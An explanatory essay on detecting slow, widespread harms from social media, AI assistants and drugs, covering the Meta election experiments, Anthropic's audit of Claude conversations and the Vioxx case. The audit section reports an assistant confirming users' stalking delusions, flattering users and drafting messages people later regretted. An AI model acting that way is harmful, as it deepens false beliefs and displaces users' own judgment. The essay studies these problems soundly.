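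A third experiment from the same project removed posts by sources that had repeatedly published misinformation. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) found no effect on attitudes. The computer scientist Marian-Andrei Rizoiu describes the experiment in UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Half of nearly 16,000 volunteers had these posts removed for three months, and none of the ten outcomes on each platform changed, including belief in false claims. But this removed about three of the 250 posts a typical Facebook user saw each day. A source also counted as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it publishing falsehoods at least twice, so falsehoods from any other source stayed in the feed.

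In *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?*, Tom Cunningham, a former data scientist at Facebook, reviews three of the project's experiments on feeds. Cunningham puts their effects on affective polarisation below 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1 standard deviations over 40 years. This comparison doesn't establish that social media explains almost none of the rise.

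### One person leaves and everyone else stays

When someone leaves Facebook for six weeks, their friends are still on it, newspapers still choose stories that people will share, and politicians still write posts that will spread. If these things affect people, they affect both those who left and those who stayed, so comparing the two groups can't reveal the effect.

A simple formula shows how much this could matter:

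polarisation due to Facebook = a × (own use) + b × (share of other people who use it)

Both quantities in brackets run from 0 to 1. Suppose a is 0.03 SD and b is 0.30 SD. A person who leaves goes from 0.33 to 0.30, so the experiment measures an effect of 0.03. If everyone left, polarisation would fall by 0.33, 11 times as much. The experiment measures a correctly, and a is what someone needs to know when deciding whether to leave. But it provides no information about b, which could be large, zero or negative.

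Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, describes several ways social media could still affect a teenager who quits. Her friends may show posts to her on their phones, or pass on anxiety from what they have read. If they organise their social lives online, quitting may leave her more isolated than before. News outlets may also publish more negative stories because those stories get shared, and she will read them anyway. Felton adds that heavy use may have helpful effects too, by pushing companies to remove harmful content.

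Social media's influence on politicians is even harder to measure in an experiment, because voters without social media accounts hear the same politicians on television. Iyer, in *What Can We Learn From the First Studies*, argues that the election experiments don't address the strongest criticism of social media, that ranking posts by engagement rewards people for producing divisive material. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, cite a study that found a 23% rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that uncivil tweets received.

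Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to testing whether high demand causes blackouts. If engineers raise demand at a few substations, the rest of the grid compensates and there is no blackout. If they raise it at many, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. The treated and untreated substations look alike in both cases, so a naive analyst would conclude both times that demand doesn't cause blackouts.

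Leaving a platform may also fail to undo the effects of joining it. By 2020 many participants had been on Facebook for years, and five weeks away might not reverse an opinion formed over that time. If their opinions stayed the same, that wouldn't show that Facebook had never influenced them. The college study partly avoided both problems because it measured the effects of Facebook's arrival in a whole community, where most students joined and affected one another.

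None of this shows that Facebook did polarise America. Cunningham guesses that the total effect of social media is 10 or 20 times what experiments of this kind would measure. The measured effects were below 0.03 SD, so the total would be at most about 0.6 SD, roughly half of the national rise. Cunningham doubts that social media accounts for most of the rise, because polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries haven't seen a similar increase. These seem better reasons for doubt than the null results.

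### Randomising whole towns or schools

One remedy is to assign people who know each other together, as a group. Felton contrasts a trial that asks one student in each school to quit with one that asks every student in half of the schools to quit. The second would also measure the effect of having friends who have quit.

Such a trial would still miss some of the effect. Suppose that, of the 0.30 SD in the example, 0.10 comes from people in the same town and 0.20 from national news and politics. If everyone in a town left Facebook, polarisation there would fall by 0.13 SD, which is closer than 0.03 to the true effect of 0.33 but still less than half of it.

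In practice, many people would stay on Facebook. Felton reports that in a recent trial of this kind, only about 33% of the other members of each group complied with a request to deactivate their accounts. If only a third of the town left Facebook, the average fall in the example would be just 0.04 SD. Researchers would struggle to detect that, because assigning groups rather than individuals makes estimates much less precise, as it would in Estonia's schools. The recent trial nevertheless found some evidence that the effect per person is larger when a whole group takes part.

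Cost is also a problem. The election experiment offered users $150 each to stay off Facebook, which would have cost about $1.4 million if everyone had accepted and complied. Making the same offer in 50 towns with 10,000 users each would cost up to $75 million.

A company testing a feature can avoid most of this, because it doesn't have to pay people to change a feed that it controls. It could give one ranking system to every user in some towns and another to every user elsewhere. The developer of an assistant could likewise vary by town whether the assistant opens with a verdict, which would help measure effects that spread between neighbours. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend testing specific design choices like these, partly because a company can act on the results. Knowing the total effect of social media would be less useful, since hardly anyone proposes to abolish it.

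### Sixty-three changes to the comparison group

Another problem with the chronological feed experiment is that its comparison condition, Facebook's ordinary feed, changed while the experiment was running. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the ordinary feed during that time to limit false claims of voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues hadn't reported these changes.

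Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% from election day until the following March. This matters because Guess and colleagues had found that the ordinary feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, which readers could take to mean that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

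The emergency changes could explain a little under half of the reported difference. If the chronological feed's untrustworthy content is set at 100, the ordinary feed's was 59. If the changes had cut the ordinary feed's figure by 24% throughout the experiment, it would have been about 78 without them, still lower than the chronological feed's. The changes overlapped with only about the last seven weeks of the three-month experiment, which would make their share of the difference smaller. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

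Guess and colleagues had acknowledged that the results might have been different with another ranking system. Bagchi and colleagues consider this acknowledgment inadequate because the comparison condition changed partway through the study. The editors of *Science*, which published the original article, responded to the criticism with an editorial. They wrote that the emergency measures might have influenced the paper's conclusions, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which quotes the Wall Street Journal.

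The criticism weakens the finding about what people saw more than the finding about what they believed. A cleaner ordinary feed would have increased the difference in how much misinformation the two groups saw, yet their attitudes still didn't diverge. But people on the chronological feed also saw posts from friends whose feeds Meta had cleaned up, so the measures may have calmed both groups. The criticism applies less to the experiment in which people left Facebook, because Meta restored their accounts on 4 November, the day after the election.

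### Independence by permission

The academics had negotiated strong protections. They registered their analysis plans in advance, took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. Meta couldn't block publication. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, another paper from the project, explains that Meta's staff wrote the code that processed the raw platform data and the outside researchers reviewed it.

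These rules prevented Meta from suppressing a result it disliked, but didn't require it to keep the product constant or publish a record of its changes. Bagchi and colleagues note that the researchers registered their experiment, while platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. The public still doesn't know exactly when most of the 63 changes were made or what effects they had. A company that knew researchers were watching could temporarily improve its product, and outsiders might never find out. There is no need to suspect Meta of doing so here, since it had an obvious public reason for its emergency measures.

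A company can also influence which findings are published first. Michael Wagner, appointed by the project as an independent observer, reported that Meta's researchers expected the feed experiments to show no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?* quotes him suggesting that this could be read as an attempt to head off regulation. Wagner called the arrangement "independence by permission" and, UTS reports, warned against making it the model for future research.

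The order mattered because the project was so slow. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, and as many as sixteen were expected in total, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. The study of people who left the platforms followed in May 2024, and the one on untrustworthy sources in July 2026, nearly six years after the election. By then Meta had ended third-party fact-checking in the United States, so nobody could repeat that experiment there. According to the 2026 study, exposure to falsehoods could now rise considerably.

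Researchers outside such partnerships have less access to data than before. Bagchi and colleagues measured the fall in untrustworthy news views using a dataset that Facebook had not updated since 2022. *Misinformed about misinformation* adds that the rollback of CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, has made independent work harder. European law now gives some researchers a right to request data, but not to run experiments.

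The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an experiment in which researchers altered the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024 without the platform's cooperation. They found that the ranking of posts affects political hostility. Outsiders can use this method to change the feeds of individual volunteers, but not of a whole town.

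## Anthropic's audit of 1.5 million conversations

A developer can look for harm after a launch without paying volunteers or altering anyone's feed, because it already has records of what people type and how the assistant replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used such records to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might be distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. The study is post-market surveillance through usage logs, and the researchers describe it as the first large-scale analysis of its kind.

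### What the researchers were looking for

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about a situation are false, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In their example, someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could lead this person to believe that the forest is only scrubland (reality distortion). It could pressure them into putting the local economy above wildlife when they don't hold that view (value-judgement distortion). Or it could draft a public comment that misstates their position and that they send anyway (action distortion).

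A transcript rarely shows a person's deeper values or what they did after the conversation, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for distortion. A doctor has similar potential to disempower a patient, because the doctor controls the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, but a good doctor doesn't disempower patients. Sharma and colleagues counted distortion as "actualised" only if the conversation contained a sign of it, such as the user's regret about a message they had already sent.

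Anthropic also rated four amplifying factors: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as during a mental health crisis. These aren't harms in themselves under the definition, but conversations where they were stronger generally had more potential for distortion.

Under Sharma and colleagues' definition, deskilling is disempowering only if the person needed the lost skill to see the world accurately, to judge by their own values or to act on them. Someone who gets GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars isn't disempowered, because they still know where they are and can still go where they want.

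That distinction is sensible, and the ability to check a news story seems to matter. But the definition concerns what happens to people, not what they can do, so someone who can no longer check a story is not disempowered under it until their assistant gives a wrong verdict.

### From transcripts to rates

The researchers took a random sample of 1,499,397 conversations from consumer accounts between 12 and 19 December 2025. They analysed it with a method called Clio, in which AI models read the conversations so that people don't have to.

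Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, first discarded conversations that were unlikely to matter, such as coding help, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the sample. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for each of the three kinds of distortion and four amplifying factors. For example, failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild reality distortion, and confirming a delusion about a government plot is severe. Opus also described the behaviour it found. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

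To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Agreement within one level is easy to reach, because a rater who called everything "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, Haiku discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

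A check of only 50 labelled conversations is a problem when severe cases are so rare. The rate of severe reality distortion potential works out to about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that Haiku passed on. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the conversations Haiku passed on as severe, those mistakes could account for the whole figure, and 50 labelled conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The summaries do suggest that many of the cases are real. Sharma and colleagues say their method gives a broad picture, not precise rates.

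### What they found

Anthropic gives these approximate rates per conversation in its own account of the study:

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value-judgement distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 50 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 6,000 |

About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential for distortion was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and appeared in less than 1% of those about software development. The researchers estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

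In these conversations, Claude agreed with what users already believed more often than it invented falsehoods, which it seldom did. It sometimes answered "CONFIRMED" when users claimed they were being watched or stalked. In other conversations it wrote users' romantic messages word for word and told them how many hours to wait before sending them. Users generally asked for this kind of help and seldom objected to it.

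The researchers found signs of actualised reality distortion in about one conversation in 2,100 and of actualised action distortion in about one in 5,600. Some people who had sent messages drafted by Claude came back and said "it wasn't me". The researchers found no actualised distortion of value judgements, but someone who has gradually taken on an assistant's values may not notice and so would not report it.

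The mild cases are closer to diffuse harm than the severe ones, which resemble acute crises. But someone who asks for a verdict on the news every evening, and gets a correct one, would probably not be counted in any of these figures. Haiku was instructed to exclude factual questions that showed healthy use of a tool, and an accurate, balanced answer would be rated "none" even if the conversation were included.

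A commenter on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a forum post about the study, asks how often chatbots give good advice that subtly erodes people's habit of deciding for themselves, and thinks such conversations could be the majority. The commenter also questions why the researchers left out coding. Both points are fair, because a count of distorted conversations leaves out any harm done by good advice, and programmers can lose skills too.

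### How many people are affected

A rate per conversation doesn't measure how many people are affected. Suppose a million people each have five conversations a week, or 260 a year, and one conversation in 1,300 has severe potential for reality distortion. That makes 200,000 such conversations a year, but they could be spread across users in very different ways.

If every conversation carries the same risk, whoever is having it, the chance that a person has at least one severe conversation in a year is

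1 − (1 − 1/1,300)^260 ≈ 18%

If the risk is instead confined to a small group, half of whose conversations are severe, that group would have to make up one user in 650 to produce the same overall rate.

| In a year, among a million users | Risk spread evenly | Risk confined to a few |
|---|---|---|
| Severe conversations | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| People with at least one | about 181,000 | about 1,540 |
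| Severe conversations per affected person | about 1.1 | 130 |

Mild reality distortion occurs in one conversation in 60. By the same calculation, it would affect 99% of users at least once in a year if all users faced the same risk, and about 3% if it were confined to people who experience it in half their conversations.

If the risk is spread evenly across users, the developer would have to change how the assistant treats everyone, whereas concentrated risk would mean that a small number of people need help, perhaps from a doctor. The severe cases seem more likely to be concentrated, since few people hold elaborate beliefs about being followed. The study doesn't establish this, because the models rated each conversation separately and the researchers don't report how many people were behind the severe ones.

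Anthropic could count the separate accounts that produced severe conversations over a few months without reading anybody's messages. It can evidently tell accounts apart, because for a later study of how people seek personal guidance, it sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000.

### A rise during 2025

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for trends in conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which Anthropic keeps longer. They analysed more than 500,000 of these conversations, dating from October 2024 to November 2025. Moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025.

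The increase followed the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May, but it continued over several months, which a release alone wouldn't explain. Users also rated more conversations about risky subjects such as relationships and mental health, but this can't fully explain the increase because the rate rose within those subjects too. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started to rate their conversations.

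Another possibility is that better models gave people fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so other conversations made up more of the sample. Thumbs-down ratings fell from 24% of the total in October 2024 to 16% a year later. If the only change was that people submitted fewer complaints, the share of every other kind of conversation would have grown by about a tenth. That looks too small to explain a sharp rise, although the mix of conversations that people liked may also have changed.

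### Approval in the moment and regret later

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average of about 80%. That share was below average when people showed signs of having acted against their values, but still above average when people had adopted false beliefs. People who have been convinced of a conspiracy may be grateful because, unlike people who regret sending a message, they don't know that something went wrong.

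Developers can turn such approval into a training reward, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the researchers also tested a preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and produces scores used to train assistants. They invented 360 conversations that tempted an assistant to take over the user's thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each. The researchers then selected the reply that the preference model scored highest from larger and larger sets. If the scores had favoured disempowering replies, these would have become more common among the selected replies as the sets grew, but their share barely changed. The preference model therefore neither encouraged disempowering replies much nor reliably discouraged them.

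The test is only as reliable as its definition of a disempowering reply. In one conversation, a user with a deadline hasn't eaten by 1 p.m. and asks the assistant to decide what to do. The preference model scored a reply that told the user to stop and eat at 0.84, and one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user at −0.14. The study counts the first reply as disempowering, but most people in that position would probably find it helpful. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the model grading the replies was inconsistent, and that people's approval may reflect a real wish to defer.

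### What the logs leave out

The audit can't show whether a person changed, because it examined each conversation separately. If someone argued with Claude's verdicts in March and accepted them without question by December, each transcript might look acceptable. A developer could detect that change in behaviour by following accounts over time, but the change alone wouldn't show why the person stopped arguing. They might have lost the habit of checking, or the assistant might have earned their trust.

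The logs also don't show most of what happens outside the chat. If Claude drafts a resignation letter, the user may never send it, or may send it and regret it for years without mentioning it to Claude again. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actualised distortion are probably a lower bound. That is reasonable if their ratings of actualised distortion are accurate, but they checked those ratings on only a handful of examples.

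We also don't know what would have happened without the assistant. A person who believes their neighbours are spying on them might otherwise have asked a sceptical friend, joined a forum full of believers, or kept the belief to themselves. And the audit didn't weigh the distortions against conversations in which Claude corrected a false belief, so we can't tell from it whether Claude leaves people better or worse informed overall.

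### Measuring again in 2026

Repeating the audit would at least show whether the rates are changing. Anthropic's related guidance study doesn't repeat it, because it measured sycophancy in conversations where people sought personal guidance. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic then changed its training, and reports that the rate in relationship guidance was half as high in Claude Opus 4.7 as in Opus 4.6. OpenAI's system cards also compare successive models on emotional reliance, sometimes using real traffic. Both companies measure the assistant's output, and less flattery doesn't necessarily mean that people are handing over fewer decisions.

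Sharma and colleagues published their prompts, so OpenAI and Google could run the same audit on their own assistants, and Anthropic could run it on another week of Claude conversations. They would all have to keep using the same model as the rater, or re-rate some old conversations with any new model, because a stricter rater could make an unchanged assistant look worse.

### Reports from users

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking the public instead. People would report seemingly harmful experiences with a particular system, an organisation would look for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action. ChatGPT users, for example, might submit a transcript with a note, and OpenAI might return to an earlier model if the reports showed widespread, dangerous flattery.

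Clio searches all kinds of conversations for patterns, while this system would collect only conversations that somebody thought had gone wrong. It could also take reports from relatives, who may notice a delusion that the user doesn't.

Combining the reports is essential to the proposal. The American consumer finance regulator passes each complaint to the bank concerned, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or new law that has resulted from its complaints database as a whole. By contrast, analysts search the country's vaccine reporting system for side effects that people report unusually often. Their work helped show that the heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines mainly affected younger men.

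Dai and colleagues expect noisy reports, people who don't bother to report, and companies that ignore what they learn. The reports would also miss any harm that people don't notice, and the thumbs ratings suggest that many people with distorted beliefs would send in praise. A developer could partly address this by following up later, for example by showing people advice they received a month ago and asking whether they followed it and would do so again. That would reveal some regret, but not the loss of a skill that people hadn't noticed losing.

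### A duty to look

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* bases developers' duty to look for harm on a comparison with fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has power over another person's interests and must use it for that person's benefit. The paper argues that developers take on this role when they design an assistant to seem concerned for its users and invite them to rely on it over months. Trustees must find out what they need to know to do their job well. By the same reasoning, a developer that could detect a slowly accumulating harm but doesn't look for it has failed its users, even if it could not have prevented the harm.

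The developer would monitor its whole user population for gradual drift as well as sudden crises, and write down in advance what it will do about each. If it claims that some kind of monitoring would cost too much, outsiders with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine the claim and publish what they find.

Privacy complicates this duty. Sharma and colleagues say privacy restrictions limited them to single transcripts, so they can't count the people affected. Under the fiduciary argument, such limits are acceptable if their real purpose is to protect privacy, but not if a company designs its systems so that it can't learn of harm. To tell the difference, outsiders would need to see the company's records of its reasons.

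Critics of similar proposals for online platforms object that such duties are hard to enforce for so many users, and that calling a company a fiduciary could replace stronger regulation. The paper offers the duties as a guide to how companies should organise themselves, to be used alongside regulation. Even conscientious monitoring of conversations can't test whether users can check a fact on their own.

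Anthropic has tried a limited form of outside review. Its *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each chose their own questions and analysed about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* adds that the teams never received raw transcripts or anything identifying users, and had about 60 days for the analysis. The pilot lets outsiders ask questions that the company might not, but it does not let them inspect the company's own monitoring or its cost.

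### Surveys linked to usage

Sharma and colleagues recommend interviewing users, analysing several sessions together and running randomised trials. A developer could combine the first two by asking a random sample of users for permission to link their logs to a short survey, repeated every three months. Users would report what they had done with the assistant's advice and answer a few questions without its help. The developer could then see whether people who stop questioning the assistant also get worse at judging claims on their own.

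A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain only about eight with severe potential for reality distortion. To study these cases, the developer would have to invite a disproportionate number of users whose conversations its models had flagged. But an invitation could then reveal to a distressed person that a model had classified them as deluded. The developer could avoid this by sending identically worded invitations to a larger number of other users.

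Linked surveys still wouldn't show what caused a decline, because people choose how to use an assistant. To find out, the developer could give the same survey to a holdout group whose assistant behaves differently.

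## The painkiller Vioxx: how drug surveillance missed a common harm

Medicine regulators have far more experience watching products after release than AI companies do, but they too can miss widespread harm. The best-known case is Vioxx, a painkiller that the American company Merck sold from May 1999 to September 2004. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 80 million people took it. The drug increased their risk of heart attack and stroke. Doctors and patients could report suspected side effects throughout those five years, but only clinical trials established the danger.

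### A painkiller that was easier on the stomach

Older painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, but blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach lining and cause bleeding. Vioxx (rofecoxib) mainly blocks COX-2.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Vioxx after a six-month priority review. Sandra Kweder, a senior FDA official, told the Senate that the agency's data on about 5,000 patients who had taken the drug showed no rise in heart attacks or strokes (*Statement of Sandra Kweder, M.D*, 2004). David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, told the same hearing that one Merck trial before approval had found nearly seven times the risk of heart attack (*Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH*, 2004). Both statements may be true, because very few heart attacks in a single trial can produce a large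 ratio.

At that point, the evidence that Vioxx spared the stomach used visible ulcers as a proxy for serious bleeding. Doctors had examined patients' stomachs with a camera and found fewer ulcers in those taking Vioxx than in those taking ibuprofen, but many ulcers never bleed. A later trial confirmed that Vioxx also caused fewer cases of serious bleeding. According to Jenkins and Seligman (2005), in an FDA memo titled *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, a similar drug, Celebrex, also reduced visible ulcers, but a trial of about 8,000 patients found no difference in serious bleeding.

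### VIGOR: a warning with two explanations

The VIGOR trial confirmed the benefit of Vioxx and also gave the first strong warning about it. Researchers randomly assigned 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis to Vioxx or naproxen and followed them for a median of nine months. The dose of Vioxx was twice the maximum for long-term use. Bombardier, Laine and colleagues (2000), in *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, reported that 56 people on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen had ulcers, bleeding or other serious stomach problems. But by the corrected count, 20 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen.

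VIGOR had no placebo group, because people with rheumatoid arthritis would have had to go without pain relief. The trial therefore could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen, the comparison drug, prevented them. Bombardier and colleagues presented the result as a lower rate of heart attacks with naproxen, and Merck promoted to doctors the explanation that naproxen was protective. To account for the whole gap, naproxen would have had to prevent four heart attacks in five, far more than aspirin does. A developer that compares two versions of an assistant faces the same ambiguity. If users of the new version are worse at judging claims, the new version may have harmed their judgment or the old one may have improved it.

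The published paper also left out three of the heart attacks, all in people taking Vioxx. The journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors knew about them more than four months before publication. The paper had found no significant difference in heart attacks among the 96% of patients who did not already need aspirin for their hearts. All three missing cases were in this group, and including them raised its number of heart attacks on Vioxx from 9 to 12, compared with 4 on the other drug.

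In September 2001, the FDA warned Merck that it was misrepresenting the risk and that no adequate studies supported its account of naproxen (California Healthline's *FDA Warns Merck about ‘Misleading’ Arthritis Drug Ads*). In a bulletin that year, Merck told its sales staff not to start discussions about an FDA meeting on the drug's safety (Los Angeles Times' *Vioxx Risks Not Part of Sales Pitch, Files Reveal*). The FDA added the VIGOR findings to the drug's label in April 2002. According to Graham, this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

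### APPROVe: 72 events settle the question

Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could prevent polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. The trial, APPROVe, compared Vioxx with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain its result. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports that 2,586 patients took either a placebo or the highest recommended long-term dose of Vioxx for up to three years. Forty-six people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo had heart attacks, strokes or other confirmed clotting events. After allowing for time in the trial, the risk was 1.92 times as high with Vioxx, with a margin of error from 1.19 to 3.11.

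A standard formula gives the number of events, in both groups together, that a trial needs to detect a given relative risk reliably:

events needed ≈ 31 / (ln relative risk)²

A trial needs about 65 events to detect a doubling of risk, so APPROVe was only just large enough. A trial would need about 3,400 events to detect a 10% rise, 47 times as many as APPROVe recorded. A drug that raised the risk of heart attack by 10% could therefore hurt thousands of people without any trial of this kind showing it.

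The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that researchers discovered the harm "only by happenstance", in a trial about polyps. Kweder credited the FDA, which had pressed Merck to monitor heart risks in all its continuing trials. Both accounts have some merit. Merck ran APPROVe for another purpose, but the researchers had planned to count heart attacks, and an outside committee confirmed each case without knowing which treatment the patient had received. An AI developer could similarly add a test of unaided reasoning to a holdout experiment it was already running for commercial reasons.

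APPROVe had no formal stopping rule. In September 2004, its outside safety board recommended ending the trial about two months early, and Merck then withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The drug had earned $2.5 billion the year before. KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns* quotes the chief executive saying that Merck could probably have kept selling it with a new label, but that patients had alternatives. No rule set in advance required Merck to act, and it might have decided differently if the drug had no substitute.

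Bresalier and colleagues reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months. The final analysis, *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), included at least a year of follow-up after treatment for most patients. It found the data compatible with a risk that rose early and lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug. When a trial records few events in its first months, researchers can't easily tell whether a harm starts late or immediately.

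Estimates of the total damage are rough. Graham applied the risks from the two trials to American use of the drug and estimated 88,000 to 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. Moslemzadeh and colleagues mention a possible 1.3 million extra cases worldwide, including strokes. That figure is probably much too high, because it applies the risk from APPROVe, where people took Vioxx for an average of 2.4 years, to everyone who ever used it.

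### Why the reports didn't show it

Suppose a million people take a new drug for a year. Without it, one of them would have had a certain kind of liver failure and 8,000 would have had a heart attack.

| Among a million users | Liver failure | Heart attack |
|---|---|---|
| Expected without the drug | 1 | 8,000 |
| Cases that occur | 50 | 16,000 |
| Share of cases due to the drug | 98% | 50% |

The drug causes over 160 times as many heart attacks as liver failures, but the liver failures are much easier to notice. Liver failure is so rare that a doctor who sees a case will ask what the patient has been taking, while a heart attack in a 70-year-old has many other possible causes. If 20,000 doctors each treat 50 of the drug's users, the average doctor sees 0.8 heart attacks among them that year, compared with 0.4 without the drug.

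A regulator that collects all the doctors' reports still has a problem, because the number of reports depends on two unknowns:

reports = cases × share of cases that doctors report

Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious drug reactions go unreported. If doctors report a tenth of the liver failures, the regulator receives five reports. It would expect only one if the drug were harmless, even if doctors reported every case. But 160 reports of heart attacks could be 1% of 16,000 cases or 2% of the normal 8,000, and the regulator doesn't know which.

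Jenkins and Seligman conclude that "small increases in common adverse events are impossible to detect" from voluntary reports. For the same reason, they do not accept the long use of older painkillers as evidence that those drugs are safe for the heart. Their memo also describes a rare harm that voluntary reports did reveal. Doctors had reported seven deaths from severe skin reactions in people taking Bextra, another COX-2 drug, and the reactions seemed more common than with similar drugs. Because Bextra had no proven advantage to offset this risk, Jenkins and Seligman recommended asking its maker, Pfizer, to withdraw it.

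A weaker grasp of facts would be even harder to report. Suppose 40% of a million people would get a basic question about vaccines wrong, and a year of using an assistant lowers their factual knowledge by 0.05 SD. The share who get it wrong rises to about 42%. Nobody could tell the extra 20,000 people from the 400,000 who would have been wrong anyway, and the 20,000 wouldn't know they had been affected. Hospitals record the date and diagnosis of a heart attack, but no doctor diagnoses a loss of factual knowledge, so there is no record to search. Researchers would have to test about 10,000 people in each of two comparable groups to detect a change from 40% to 42%.

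### Looking for the harm in health records

Regulators can search medical records for people who took a drug and check what happened to them, instead of relying on reports. After VIGOR, the FDA began such a study with Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. It covered 1.39 million patients, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says*. The risk of heart attack or sudden cardiac death was 3.7 times as high with high-dose Vioxx as with Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high with the lower dose.

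But the study took nearly three years, and Graham, who led it, first presented it a month before Merck withdrew the drug. Graham testified that managers had pressed him for a softer conclusion. Kweder said the managers had raised questions about the methods and that Graham had revised the conclusion voluntarily. Other studies of health records disagreed, and most put the relative risk for COX-2 drugs between about 0.8 and 1.5. Differences between the people who take each drug can easily create or hide an effect of that size.

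Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British doctors' records to see how soon anyone could have found the harm. One of their methods compared each patient with themselves at earlier times. If Vioxx causes heart attacks, people should be more likely to have been taking it in the three months before an attack than in earlier three-month periods. This comparison removes the influence of anything about a person that stays constant, such as their genes. It would have found a significant association within two years of the drug's launch in Britain, while a conventional comparison with other, similar patients would have taken three.

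These results are encouraging, but the researchers already knew which drug and which harm to look for. Over the whole period, the first method gave an 83% increase in risk and the second gave 18%. Part of the first figure may come from the drug's growing popularity. As more people start a new drug, a patient is more likely to be taking it in the later period, whether or not it does harm. A study that compared assistant users with their earlier selves would have the same problem.

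### New powers, and late studies

In 2007 Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over drugs already on sale. The agency can now require a company to run a safety study after approval, on a set timetable, and fine it if it doesn't. It can also restrict how a drug is distributed. For example, pharmacies may give the acne drug isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, only to registered patients, and those who could become pregnant must first have a negative pregnancy test.

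The same law required the FDA to build a system for routinely searching health records, which became Sentinel. The agency sends a question to insurers and health care providers that hold records on well over 100 million people. Each runs the analysis on its own data and generally returns only summary results. Sentinel is well suited to detecting a harm like that of Vioxx because the records show both who received the drug and who had a heart attack.

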